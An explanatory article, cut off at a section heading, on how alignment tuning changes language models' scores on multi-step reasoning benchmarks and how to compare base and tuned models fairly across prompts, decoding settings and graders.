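# Why alignment tuning improves language models on multi-step tasks, and when it does not

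## Base models, tuned models and multi-step tasks

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word). This pretraining produces a base model. In alignment tuning, they train the base model further on examples of good responses and on judgements of which responses are better, until it works as an assistant. Developers introduced alignment tuning to make models helpful and safe to talk to, but tuned models also tend to outscore their base models on problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems or questions that combine two facts. The reason for the gain is harder to establish than the gain itself. A fifty-point gain on a mathematics test may mean that the model has learned mathematics, or only that it now puts its answer where the grading program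 can read it.

### The same question, before and after tuning

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts two models with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The models are Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by tuning it. The base model continues with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline from a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 stops after two sentences, which give Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

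Both models gave the right name first. A grader who searches the output for "George W. Bush" would score them equally, but one who requires a clean, finished answer would fail the base model.

A base model may also not answer at all. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) traces this behaviour to the training objective, which rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is correct. Good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistakes, and a base model that has learned this pattern can complete "Answer:" with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. A program that reads only the first letter after "Answer:" records this as a failure of reasoning.

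Chan and colleagues tested how much correctness matters to base models by giving 13 of them thousands of short arguments ending in "Therefore,". Half were valid, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". In the other half, the second premise was "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Most of the models completed the valid arguments with "Sam made dinner" and the invalid ones with "Ann had lunch" at high rates. The experiment included no tuned models, so it cannot show that tuning corrects this error, and a prompt that ends at "Therefore," pushes any writer towards some conclusion. The results do support treating a wrong continuation from a base model as weak evidence that the model could not have solved the problem.

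### The training stages

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good worked example because its developers published the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. It trains the model to give the highest possible probability to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it.

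**Mid-training** keeps that objective and changes the data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and defines it as a phase between pretraining and later tuning, shorter than pretraining but longer than tuning, that mixes more specialised data with general text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics and code. The data also included instructions with responses, and thinking traces, which are long worked solutions written by other models. Ettinger and colleagues tested an intermediate version of this mix with and without the instructions and traces, holding the total number of tokens constant. The base model's average on mathematics was 48.7 with them and 43.1 without, and its averages on all the other groups of tasks were also higher with them. Modern base models have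 therefore often already been trained on the kind of data that tuning uses, so comparing one with its tuned version will understate the effect of such data.

**Instruction tuning** trains a model on pairs of instructions and good responses. A chat template, a set of fixed markers, separates the user's turn from the assistant's. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but developers usually compute the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) only on the response. The model therefore reads the instruction as context but learns to write responses rather than imitate users. Chan and colleagues add that the responses in such data are always meant to be successful. A likely continuation after the assistant's marker is therefore correct far more often than a likely continuation of text on the open web. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.2 million prompts at this stage.

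**Preference tuning** trains on comparisons between responses and scores each response as a whole. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which predicts which of two responses a judge would prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) writes this penalty as the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of the response to the original model's, multiplied by a constant that sets the penalty's strength. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

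For many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Nobody stated a preference between the two, so the word "preference" can mislead. On a mathematics prompt, such a pair will often contrast a sound solution with a faulty one, so preference tuning could teach much more than tone.

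**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. The model writes a solution, and the program rewards it if the final answer matches the known one. One common method, group relative policy optimization, samples several solutions to the same problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound solution. If every sampled solution is wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

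### What "instruct" and "chat" refer to

Developers label tuned models "instruct" or "chat", but the training behind these labels has changed greatly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with roughly ten thousand instruction examples, a reward model and RLHF. Lambert reports that by late 2024 the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist models, each with much reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

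*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a model named "Instruct" whose developers ran RLVR on problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to raise its scores on them. Its lead over the base model on GSM8K is therefore little evidence about the effect of instruction or preference tuning.

We can examine each training stage separately in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a later release in the Olmo 3 family. The figures are percentages from Ettinger and colleagues.

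| Benchmark | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| BigBenchHard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (recall of obscure facts) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

RLVR contributed 35 of the 50 points gained on AIME after instruction tuning, but only 2 of the 15 gained on BigBenchHard. The two scores that depend mostly on recall hardly changed, and RLVR lowered both slightly. Whether alignment tuning helped therefore depends on the benchmark, even within one model, and can't be determined from the final scores alone.

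The instruction-tuning stage of this model started from a sibling that had already trained on thinking traces, not from the base model. On an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version, starting from that sibling added 5.6 points on MATH. The base model's MATH score, 43.8, also comes from a different test suite from the table's scores, so subtracting it from 74.4 would mix the effect of tuning with the effect of changing the test.

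### Multi-step tasks and how researchers score them

A multi-step task is one in which the answer depends on intermediate results. For example, if a school buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of 15 pupils, finding how many are left takes three steps: 12 × 8 = 96, 15 × 5 = 75 and 96 − 75 = 21. An error in any step makes the answer wrong. The steps can also be facts. To answer "Which river runs through the city where Mozart was born?", a model needs to know that Mozart was born in Salzburg and that the Salzach runs through Salzburg. This is a two-hop question, the simplest kind of multi-hop question, and a model can fail it because it lacks either fact or because it knows both but doesn't combine them.

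Six benchmarks recur in research on these tasks:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems in arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.
- MMLU asks four-option questions across 57 subjects, many of which need recall more than working.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options and more questions that call for reasoning.
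- HotpotQA asks questions whose answers combine facts from different Wikipedia articles.
- MedCalc (in full, MedCalc-Bench) gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical quantity, such as a risk score, so the model must pick the right formula, find the inputs and do the arithmetic.

A model's score on any of these depends on how the tester writes the prompt. A few-shot prompt includes several solved examples before the real question, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. The examples matter most for a base model, which otherwise has little indication that it should give an answer or what form the answer should take. The tester may also ask for the final answer alone or for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out the intermediate steps first.

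Accuracy on a single attempt is the usual measure, but two others also help show what tuning has changed. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which researchers estimate from a larger batch of samples. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@100 can solve many problems, but not reliably. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error, the common summary, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Tuning can raise accuracy while damaging calibration, which is a drawback on a long chain of steps because the user has a harder time telling which answers to check.

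### How small errors compound

Suppose a model must get all eight steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*⁸.

| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on the eight-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

A modest improvement in the per-step success rate, from 0.90 to 0.95, raises the task score by 23 points. Someone who saw only the task scores might well conclude, wrongly, that the model had acquired a new skill. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 per step is a larger improvement, but it raises the task score only from 0.4% to 1.7%, which would look like no change on a small benchmark.

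Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that success falls to a level *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the per-step accuracy. For even odds of success, that is about 7 steps at an accuracy of 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. Real models violate all three of the paper's stated assumptions: constant accuracy, independent steps and no self-correction.

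Their own experiment measures one violation. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The plan and the knowledge were both in the prompt, so only execution could fail. The models answered without writing out their working. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per step, it would not have reached that point until about turn 69.

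Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting value, which suggests that the length of the text itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors increased. Much larger models nearly eliminated the effect of length, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Assuming that steps are independent therefore overestimates how well a model will do after an early mistake.

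Reinforcement learning had trained Qwen3 models in thinking mode to work through each turn before answering, and their performance held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The experiment does not show whether this was due to the reinforcement learning or to the set-up, which also removed the thinking from previous turns. The second explanation is plausible because deleting earlier history helped ordinary models as well.

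Other departures from the formula make the model score higher than predicted. A model that writes out its steps may notice a mistake and repair it. Errors also cluster in the harder problems. If a model is perfect on half the problems and 0.80 accurate per step on the rest, its average is 0.90 per step, but it completes 58% of eight-step tasks instead of the 43% the formula predicts. Although the formula predicts particular scores poorly, it is a good guide to how sharply task scores can respond to small changes in per-step accuracy.

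### Where a gain can come from

Researchers disagree about what tuning adds. According to an early position, the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert rejects this as a general account. He thinks tuning draws out abilities latent in the base model, but suspects that even this describes only lighter recipes, now that developers use so much computing power for reinforcement learning. The dispute is easier to handle if we separate four possible sources of a gain. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) report numbers relevant to three of them in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*.

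The gain may come from format, with the base model giving correct answers that the grader missed. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, scored 4.2% on MATH-500 under strict format rules, and 61.8% when Hassid and colleagues relaxed the rules for finding the final answer in the same kind of output. Training on worked solutions raised the score to 93.6%. Format therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement measured under strict grading. The share was much smaller for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, where relaxed grading raised the score only from 2.4% to 8.7% and training raised it to 90.1%.

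The improvement may come from **step-by-step working**. The base model could solve the problem by writing out the steps but does so only when the prompt leads it to, whereas the tuned model does so by default. Writing out the steps can make a large difference. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that models answering directly, including the very large DeepSeek-V3, could not reliably add more than about six numbers in a single turn. The same models got much further without additional training when the prompt asked for a chain of thought.

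The improvement may come from **more frequent correct solutions**. The base model finds the right solution in some of its attempts, and tuning makes those attempts more common. Under relaxed grading, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 61.8% of the MATH-500 problems per attempt on average, but solved 84.2% at least once in five attempts. Much of the rise to 93.6% after tuning could therefore come from more reliably solving problems that the base model could already solve some of the time.

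Alternatively, the gain may be **new ability**, meaning that the tuned model solves problems the base model would not solve in any reasonable number of attempts. Hassid and colleagues show that tuning data can produce this, at least in a narrow field. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same worked solutions, starting from random weights with no pretraining, and it scored 79.5% on MATH-500. The training used about 100 billion tokens of mathematics, as much as Olmo 3's entire mid-training, whereas instruction tuning a few years earlier used millions. Models trained only on mathematics did badly on programming problems, with or without pretraining.

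## How to compare a base model fairly with its tuned version

A tester has to measure a gain properly before trying to explain it. A different prompt, number of attempts or grading program can change which of two models scores higher on the same benchmark, and these changes often affect a base model more than a tuned one.

A fair comparison depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a model for an application should test each one as users will use it, usually with a chat template, no solved examples and a single answer. In that test, a low score is fair for a base model that starts inventing further questions. Someone studying how tuning changed a model's ability to solve problems should measure each model's best performance under comparable conditions. The procedure below is for the second purpose. The tester finds the matching base checkpoint, chooses prompts, sets the decoding and the number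 of attempts, extracts the answers, grades them, and reports the result under several settings.

### Finding the matching base checkpoint

A fair comparison needs the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model's parameters, from which the developer began tuning, but developers do not always publish it. A tester who substitutes an older base model measures the effects of improved pretraining along with those of tuning. According to the model page *Kimi K2 Base*, Moonshot AI compared its base model with Qwen2.5-72B because it had no access to the base version of the newer Qwen3-235B. This substitution did little harm in a ranking of published base models, but it would invalidate a measurement of tuning.

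Not all of the large open-weight releases of 2026 include a base checkpoint. DeepSeek published one for each size of its V4 model, Flash and Pro. Gemma 4 comes in pretrained and instruction-tuned variants, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. Alibaba's Qwen team published a base checkpoint for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but its Qwen 3.6 collection holds only two tuned models, each in a full and a compressed version, and the August announcements of Qwen 3.8 mention no base version. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection offered one base checkpoint and three tuned models. For its 2026 successor, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists the model weights, a technical report and infrastructure code, but no base checkpoint. Testers can find more pairs in the European Open Source AI Index, which includes smaller projects with public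 base models, such as Apertus and SmolLM3.

A published base model may match only one of several tuned versions. DeepSeek's V4 base checkpoints date from April, but the company released a new tuned Flash in July and a new tuned Pro in August (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*). It is unclear whether DeepSeek built the later versions from the April checkpoints, so April's tuned models are the safer comparison.

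It can also be unclear whether a "base" model has only been pre-trained. Qwen describes its Qwen3.5 checkpoint as "pre-trained only", but a developer looking for a clean starting point still asked on the model's page whether it had been through any tuning, or any mid-training meant to make it behave like an assistant. If it had, the base model's score already includes part of the improvement usually credited to tuning.

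### Choosing a prompt for each model

Giving both models the same prompt is often unfair. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the percentage of MATH-500 problems that two Qwen2.5-Math base models solved with each of four prompts. The first, a template taken from DeepSeek's R1 model, describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. The second uses Qwen's own chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box. The third gives four solved examples before the question, and the fourth gives only the question.

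| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |

A tester who used only the R1 template would have concluded that the larger model could not solve any competition mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why these models do best without a template. By contrast, the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. Of the six base models they tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a bare question instead of continuing it.

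The choice of template affects how much training appears to improve a model. Liu and colleagues ran RLVR on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each template. Before training, the model averaged 7.9% over five mathematics benchmarks with the R1 template, 24.2% with the Qwen template and 33.1% with the bare question. With suitable training problems, every version ended near 40%, so the gains were about 32, 16 and 7 points respectively. Much of the training with the R1 template went into undoing damage done by the template.

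A tester should try several prompts on each model and keep the best for each, because *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that template choice is unreliable and does not transfer between models. A reasonable starting point is the setup in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), where tuned models received a direct question inside their chat template, base models received a statement to complete, and the general instructions stayed the same.

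The tuned model learned to give good answers after a chat template, so testing it without one may understate its problem-solving ability. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends dropping the template even for the tuned model as the fairer comparison, because doing so improved accuracy by 1–3% in detecting which models are related. That result is a poor guide to problem-solving. Testing the tuned model both with and without the template takes little extra work and would settle the question.

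Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared four pairs of base and tuned models. They asked each model for the areas of 100 places, tried several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers per question and took the most frequent one. The base version of Gemma 3 27B was right 88% of the time. The tuned version was right 59% of the time through the chat template and 58% with the same kind of completion prompt as the base model, so the template does not explain the gap. The task only requires recalling a single fact, so the result is weak evidence about multi-step work. But it shows that a base model can be much more accurate than its tuned version even when the prompts are chosen carefully.

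Khalil and Mourad chose the best prompt wording for each model using the same 100 questions on which they scored it. As they acknowledge, this makes the scores somewhat too high, especially for a model whose results vary a lot between wordings. Choosing prompts on one set of questions and scoring on another avoids the problem, provided both models get the same number of candidate prompts.

### Setting the decoding and the number of attempts

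Decoding is the rule that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so it produces one answer per prompt. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Before each draw, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one.

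If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second. At a temperature of 0.05, it is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely, so sampling is nearly the same as greedy decoding. In Khalil and Mourad's experiments, any temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 gave about the same results, but very low temperatures made 64 samples nearly identical.

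A difference in how varied the two models' answers are can create a gap in pass@k. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, 20 independent attempts will include at least one success 99.9% of the time, but 20 near-copies of one answer will do little better than a single attempt. Both models should therefore get the same number of attempts and the same sampling method, at temperatures that produce varied answers. Single-attempt accuracy should be reported alongside pass@k, since a user normally sees one answer and has no answer key for picking the right one out of twenty.

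Length limits need similar care. If a tuned model writes long solutions, a low limit cuts them off before they reach the answer. A base model may answer promptly and then invent another question, so the evaluator needs a rule for where to stop reading the output. Khalil and Mourad cut each output at the first line break, which works for a short answer such as an area in square kilometres but would delete most of a worked solution.

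### Extracting and grading the answers

One program usually finds the final answer in the model's output, and another compares it with the answer key. A mistake by either program will look like a mistake in the model's reasoning.

Suppose a tester gives 100 word problems to a base model and its tuned version, and the grader accepts an answer only if it stands alone after the words "Final answer:". The base model scores 40 and the tuned model 72. The tester then reads the 60 rejected base outputs and finds 25 in which the answer is correct but sits in the middle of a sentence or comes before a new question that the model made up. Counting these as correct raises the base score to 65 and reduces the gap from 32 points to 7, so 25 points of the original gap came from formatting.

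The tester should reread the tuned model's 28 rejected outputs by the same rule. If 4 of them also contain a correct answer, the tuned score rises to 76 and the gap is 11. Relaxing the rule only for the base model would have understated the improvement from tuning.

If you find nothing on the second reading, a gap of 7 points remains. It could be real, but 100 problems are too few to be confident that it is. Suppose both models solve 57 of the problems, only the tuned model solves another 15, and only the base model solves another 8. If the models were equally good, the 23 problems that only one model solved would split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

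A relaxed rule can also mislead, because it credits a right answer that merely appears somewhere in a long output, which gives wordy models more chances to pass. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), base models prompted without examples wrote wordy answers and scored badly on exact match, but beat their tuned versions when the grader only checked whether the output contained the right answer. The base models also led on every measure when the prompt included solved examples, so wordiness is less likely to explain the whole reversal.

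Multiple-choice tests avoid the need to extract an answer from the model's text. The tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and counts the most probable one as its answer. Because the model writes nothing, formatting can't affect its score, but the test also leaves out much of what a multi-step task is meant to measure. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* found that these scores level off, because a model can keep ranking the options correctly while its written answers still change with the prompt.

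### Reporting several settings

Any one score depends on all these choices, so a report should show how the gap between the models changes with them. At a minimum, it should give results with and without solved examples, for both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k, and under both strict and relaxed grading. It should also include the prompts, temperature and token limit. If the tuned model leads in every setting, readers can trust the direction of the effect even if they doubt its size. Readers also need to know which settings, if any, change which model leads.

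The comparison also needs more than one task, because the same pair of models can produce opposite results on different tasks. Tuning lowered Gemma 3 27B's score by 29 points when Khalil and Mourad asked it for areas. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested the same pair, along with other model families, on how characteristics are distributed in populations. The tuned version equalled or beat the base version in every family, although all the models did poorly.

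### Eight pairs of models under one test

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of this kind on multi-step tasks. They tested eight base models and the tuned version of each, from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each cell below gives the base model's pass@20 percentage, then the tuned model's. All the GSM8K and MedCalc results come from prompts that encourage a chain of thought.

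| Pair | MATH-500, standard grader | MATH-500, Math-Verify | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, eight examples | MedCalc, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.0 / 78.0 | 73.8 / 79.0 | 86.5 / 84.8 | 83.3 / 85.8 | 42.7 / 30.4 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0 / 86.2 | 70.2 / 81.8 | 86.5 / 72.0 | 93.3 / 90.1 | 61.9 / 39.3 |
| Llama3-3B | 29.0 / 67.2 | 33.6 / 64.2 | 56.7 / 61.9 | 73.9 / 81.3 | 62.1 / 28.9 |
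| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 / 73.4 | 83.0 / 83.0 | 97.7 / 67.9 | 93.0 / 96.1 | 52.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 / 78.0 | 85.2 / 84.4 | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 70.1 / 60.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6 / 59.8 | 53.2 / 56.8 | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 51.7 / 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 / 95.2 | 86.0 / 89.4 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 63.0 / 65.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.8 / 94.2 | 89.0 / 88.6 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 70.1 |

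On MATH-500, tuning raised Llama3-3B's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, while the largest base models came within a few points of their tuned versions. On zero-shot GSM8K, the base models scored higher in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.7 points for Llama3-70B. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt almost closed that gap. On MedCalc, the base models scored higher in six of the eight pairs. Munjal and colleagues conclude that the benefits of tuning are unstable, and that tuned models depend more on particular prompting patterns than on reasoning.

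The zero-shot GSM8K scores don't support that conclusion. The tuned Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, solved 94.2% of competition problems but only 67.6% of GSM8K's grade-school problems. The tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which is more than a thousand times smaller, solved 84.8% of the grade-school problems. Since a model would normally do better on easier problems, and a larger model better than a smaller one, the GSM8K scores are probably measuring something other than arithmetic.

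The output format is a likely cause. Munjal and colleagues required the tuned models to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, where a misplaced quotation mark can make a record unreadable. They did use a program to repair broken records. The base models could write freely, and a small helper model then extracted the first final answer from each output without seeing the question. Eight examples may have helped the tuned models simply by showing them what an answer should look like. Running the helper on both sets of outputs would test this explanation.

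Decoding also favoured the base models. Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding for these, starting one continuation from each of the 20 most likely first tokens and decoding greedily from there, which guarantees 20 different openings. They sampled the tuned models 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. The arithmetic above suggests that those 20 samples probably amounted to about one attempt. This can't by itself explain the tuned models' poor zero-shot results, because they did well with eight examples, but it would have kept them from making up for a bad first attempt with a later one. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left identical sampling for later work.

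Even with matched sampling, pass@20 would be a poor measure of the quality of the single answer a user receives. Moonshot AI reports that the Kimi K2 base model scores 92.1% on GSM8K with eight examples and a single answer. Munjal and colleagues report a pass@20 of 97.9% for the same model, also with eight examples. When most scores are that close to 100%, pass@20 no longer reflects real differences in reliability.

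The choice of grader affected the MATH-500 results almost as much as the choice of model. With the standard grader, the Qwen3-14B base model led its tuned version by 10.8 points. With Math-Verify, a program that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, the lead was 0.8 points. For Qwen3-8B, switching to Math-Verify eliminated the base model's 12.4-point lead. Neither grader is reliable. Munjal and colleagues checked cases by hand and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct ¼ because the model used a different typesetting command for the fraction, and that both graders had rejected a bare "C" where the answer key had the letter in brackets.

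The same problem affects Munjal and colleagues' test of robustness. On Math-Perturb Hard, which alters competition problems so that the familiar solution no longer works, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 38 points lower than on MATH-500 with the standard grader, but only 16 points lower with Math-Verify. They interpret such drops as a weakness of tuned models, but their table gives no base model scores on the altered problems, so the drops may just reflect harder problems.

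The MedCalc results have a more basic problem. The benchmark has seven categories of calculation, and in six of them the zero-shot scores of the SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B base models are identical to two decimal places. The models come from different developers, so a copying error is much more likely than a coincidence. It is also strange that the Llama base model with 3 billion parameters scores ten points higher than the one with 70 billion, and that both suspect models drop by more than 15 points when given a solved example, while the other six base models improve. The two largest leads for base models on zero-shot MedCalc, 33.1 and 22.6 points, come from these two models' scores.

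At least one more row looks misplaced, because the Qwen3-0.6B base model with one example has the same scores in every category as the Qwen3-8B base model with none. All eight base rows are also identical whether the prompt asks for a direct answer or step-by-step thinking. Munjal and colleagues may have run the base models once and used the results for both conditions. That would be defensible, but the comparison then cannot show that base models have less need than tuned models for the instruction to think step by step.

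The small models' gains on MATH-500 are least affected by these objections. Although the sampling method favoured the base models, tuned Llama3-3B led its base version by 38 points with one grader and 31 with the other, and tuned SmolLM-3B led by 14 and 12. For the large models, the study gives good reason to doubt that tuning lets them solve many more problems on these benchmarks within 20 attempts. It does not show that tuning made them worse at reasoning. It also does not show which kind of training caused any difference, since it compares only the first and last models in each developer's pipeline.

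### Whether a base model's errors measure its reasoning

The procedure so far assumes that a good enough prompt makes a base model's score meaningful. Chan and colleagues dispute this, arguing that a test should measure what a model was trained to do. Suppose a program trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones in medical images is tested on predicting the patients' sex, and does worse for older patients. This would not show that programs of the same type, if trained to predict sex, would have the same bias, because the first program's ability to predict sex is only a side effect of its training. Chan and colleagues hold that correct reasoning is likewise a side effect in a base model, which learned to produce likely text, so its errors do not show the limits of its reasoning.

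They extend the point to correct answers. Interpretability researchers have found one mechanism in language models that picks out whichever name a passage has not yet repeated, and another that copies the words that followed a name earlier. Together, these would produce the conclusions that most of the 13 base models gave in the test about Ann's lunch and Sam's dinner, whether or not the argument was valid. But the experiment measured only the models' outputs, so it does not show whether they used these mechanisms.

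Comparisons between a base model and its tuned version are therefore subject to what Chan and colleagues call the instruction-following confound. When the score rises after tuning, the model may reason better, or it may have begun to treat the prompt as a question that calls for a correct answer. They grant that base models' benchmark scores help predict how a model will do after tuning, and that some techniques can steer a base model into following instructions, but they say researchers must show that a given technique has worked. They also grant that pretraining data now often contains questions with good solutions, but reply that nobody has removed the bad solutions.

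A tester can find out what a base model is able to produce, whatever it was trained for. Solved examples make a correct answer the most likely continuation, and repeated sampling shows whether the model can produce correct solutions when its first output is something else. Chan and colleagues doubt the examples, because a model may copy only their surface features, such as the layout or how often each answer occurs. Copying the layout helps here, because it removes a difference that the tester wants removed. The layout can't supply the answers, so it doesn't explain how the Qwen2.5-Math base model solved 61.6% of MATH-500 after four examples. In Khalil and Mourad's full test, a base model prompted with examples also beat its tuned version on all six kinds of fact, which is hard to explain if the base model's outputs are unrelated to being right.

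Successes are stronger evidence about a base model's ability than failures. A correct numerical answer at the end of sound working is good evidence that the model can solve the problem, unless it saw the solution in training. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the prompt failed to elicit it, and adding examples to the prompt never fully rules out the second explanation. A base model's best score is therefore a lower bound on its ability. If the tuned model is already performing close to its own best, the gap between their scores is the most that tuning can have added.

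Correct answers also need checking when a model could reach them by a shortcut. With four options, 20 random guesses will include the correct one 99.7% of the time, so pass@20 on a multiple-choice test shows almost nothing. To guard against shallow patterns, Chan and colleagues' design suggests pairing each problem with a near-identical one on which the pattern gives the wrong answer, and crediting the model only when it gets both right.

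The gain from tuning is the tuned model's score minus the base model's. Researchers who want to measure that gain therefore can't follow Chan and colleagues' recommendation that people who study reasoning concentrate on tuned models.

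## How to test whether tuning taught format or reasoning

One way to find out what produced a fairly measured gain is to give the base model something that has the form of a good answer but little or no reasoning, such as a fixed opening word, and measure how much of the tuned model's gain this reproduces. If it reproduces most of the gain, the base model could already do the reasoning, and tuning did not have to teach it.

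### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of this work began as a test of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the early claim that alignment teaches a model little beyond format. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the hypothesis and argued that, if it is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. Three quarters of the examples came from community forums such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the model's responses with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. In a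 separate experiment on a smaller model, adding more examples without adding variety did little to improve the responses.

These results concern chat quality. The test prompts included requests for parenting advice and recipes, where a reader can judge a response without checking a chain of calculations. The training examples may also have taught more than format. Zhou and colleagues began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question. They found that this generally improved the model and suspected that it helped the model form a chain of thought.

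### Measuring how much of the gain returns

A tester needs three scores on the same problems: the base model's, the tuned model's, and the base model's with the substitute. The share of the gain that the substitute recovers is

(base with substitute − base) / (tuned − base).

If the base model scores 30, the tuned model 70, and the base model with the substitute 60, the substitute has recovered 30 of the 40 points that tuning added, or 75%.

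A high share is more informative than a low one, just as a base model's successes are more informative than its failures. A low share may only mean that the tester chose a poor substitute. Even when the share is high, tuning may have made the model solve the problems differently. The tester should also try the substitute on the tuned model. If the tuned model's score rises too, some of the substitute's benefit to the base model is separate from what tuning provides.

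### Solved examples in the prompt

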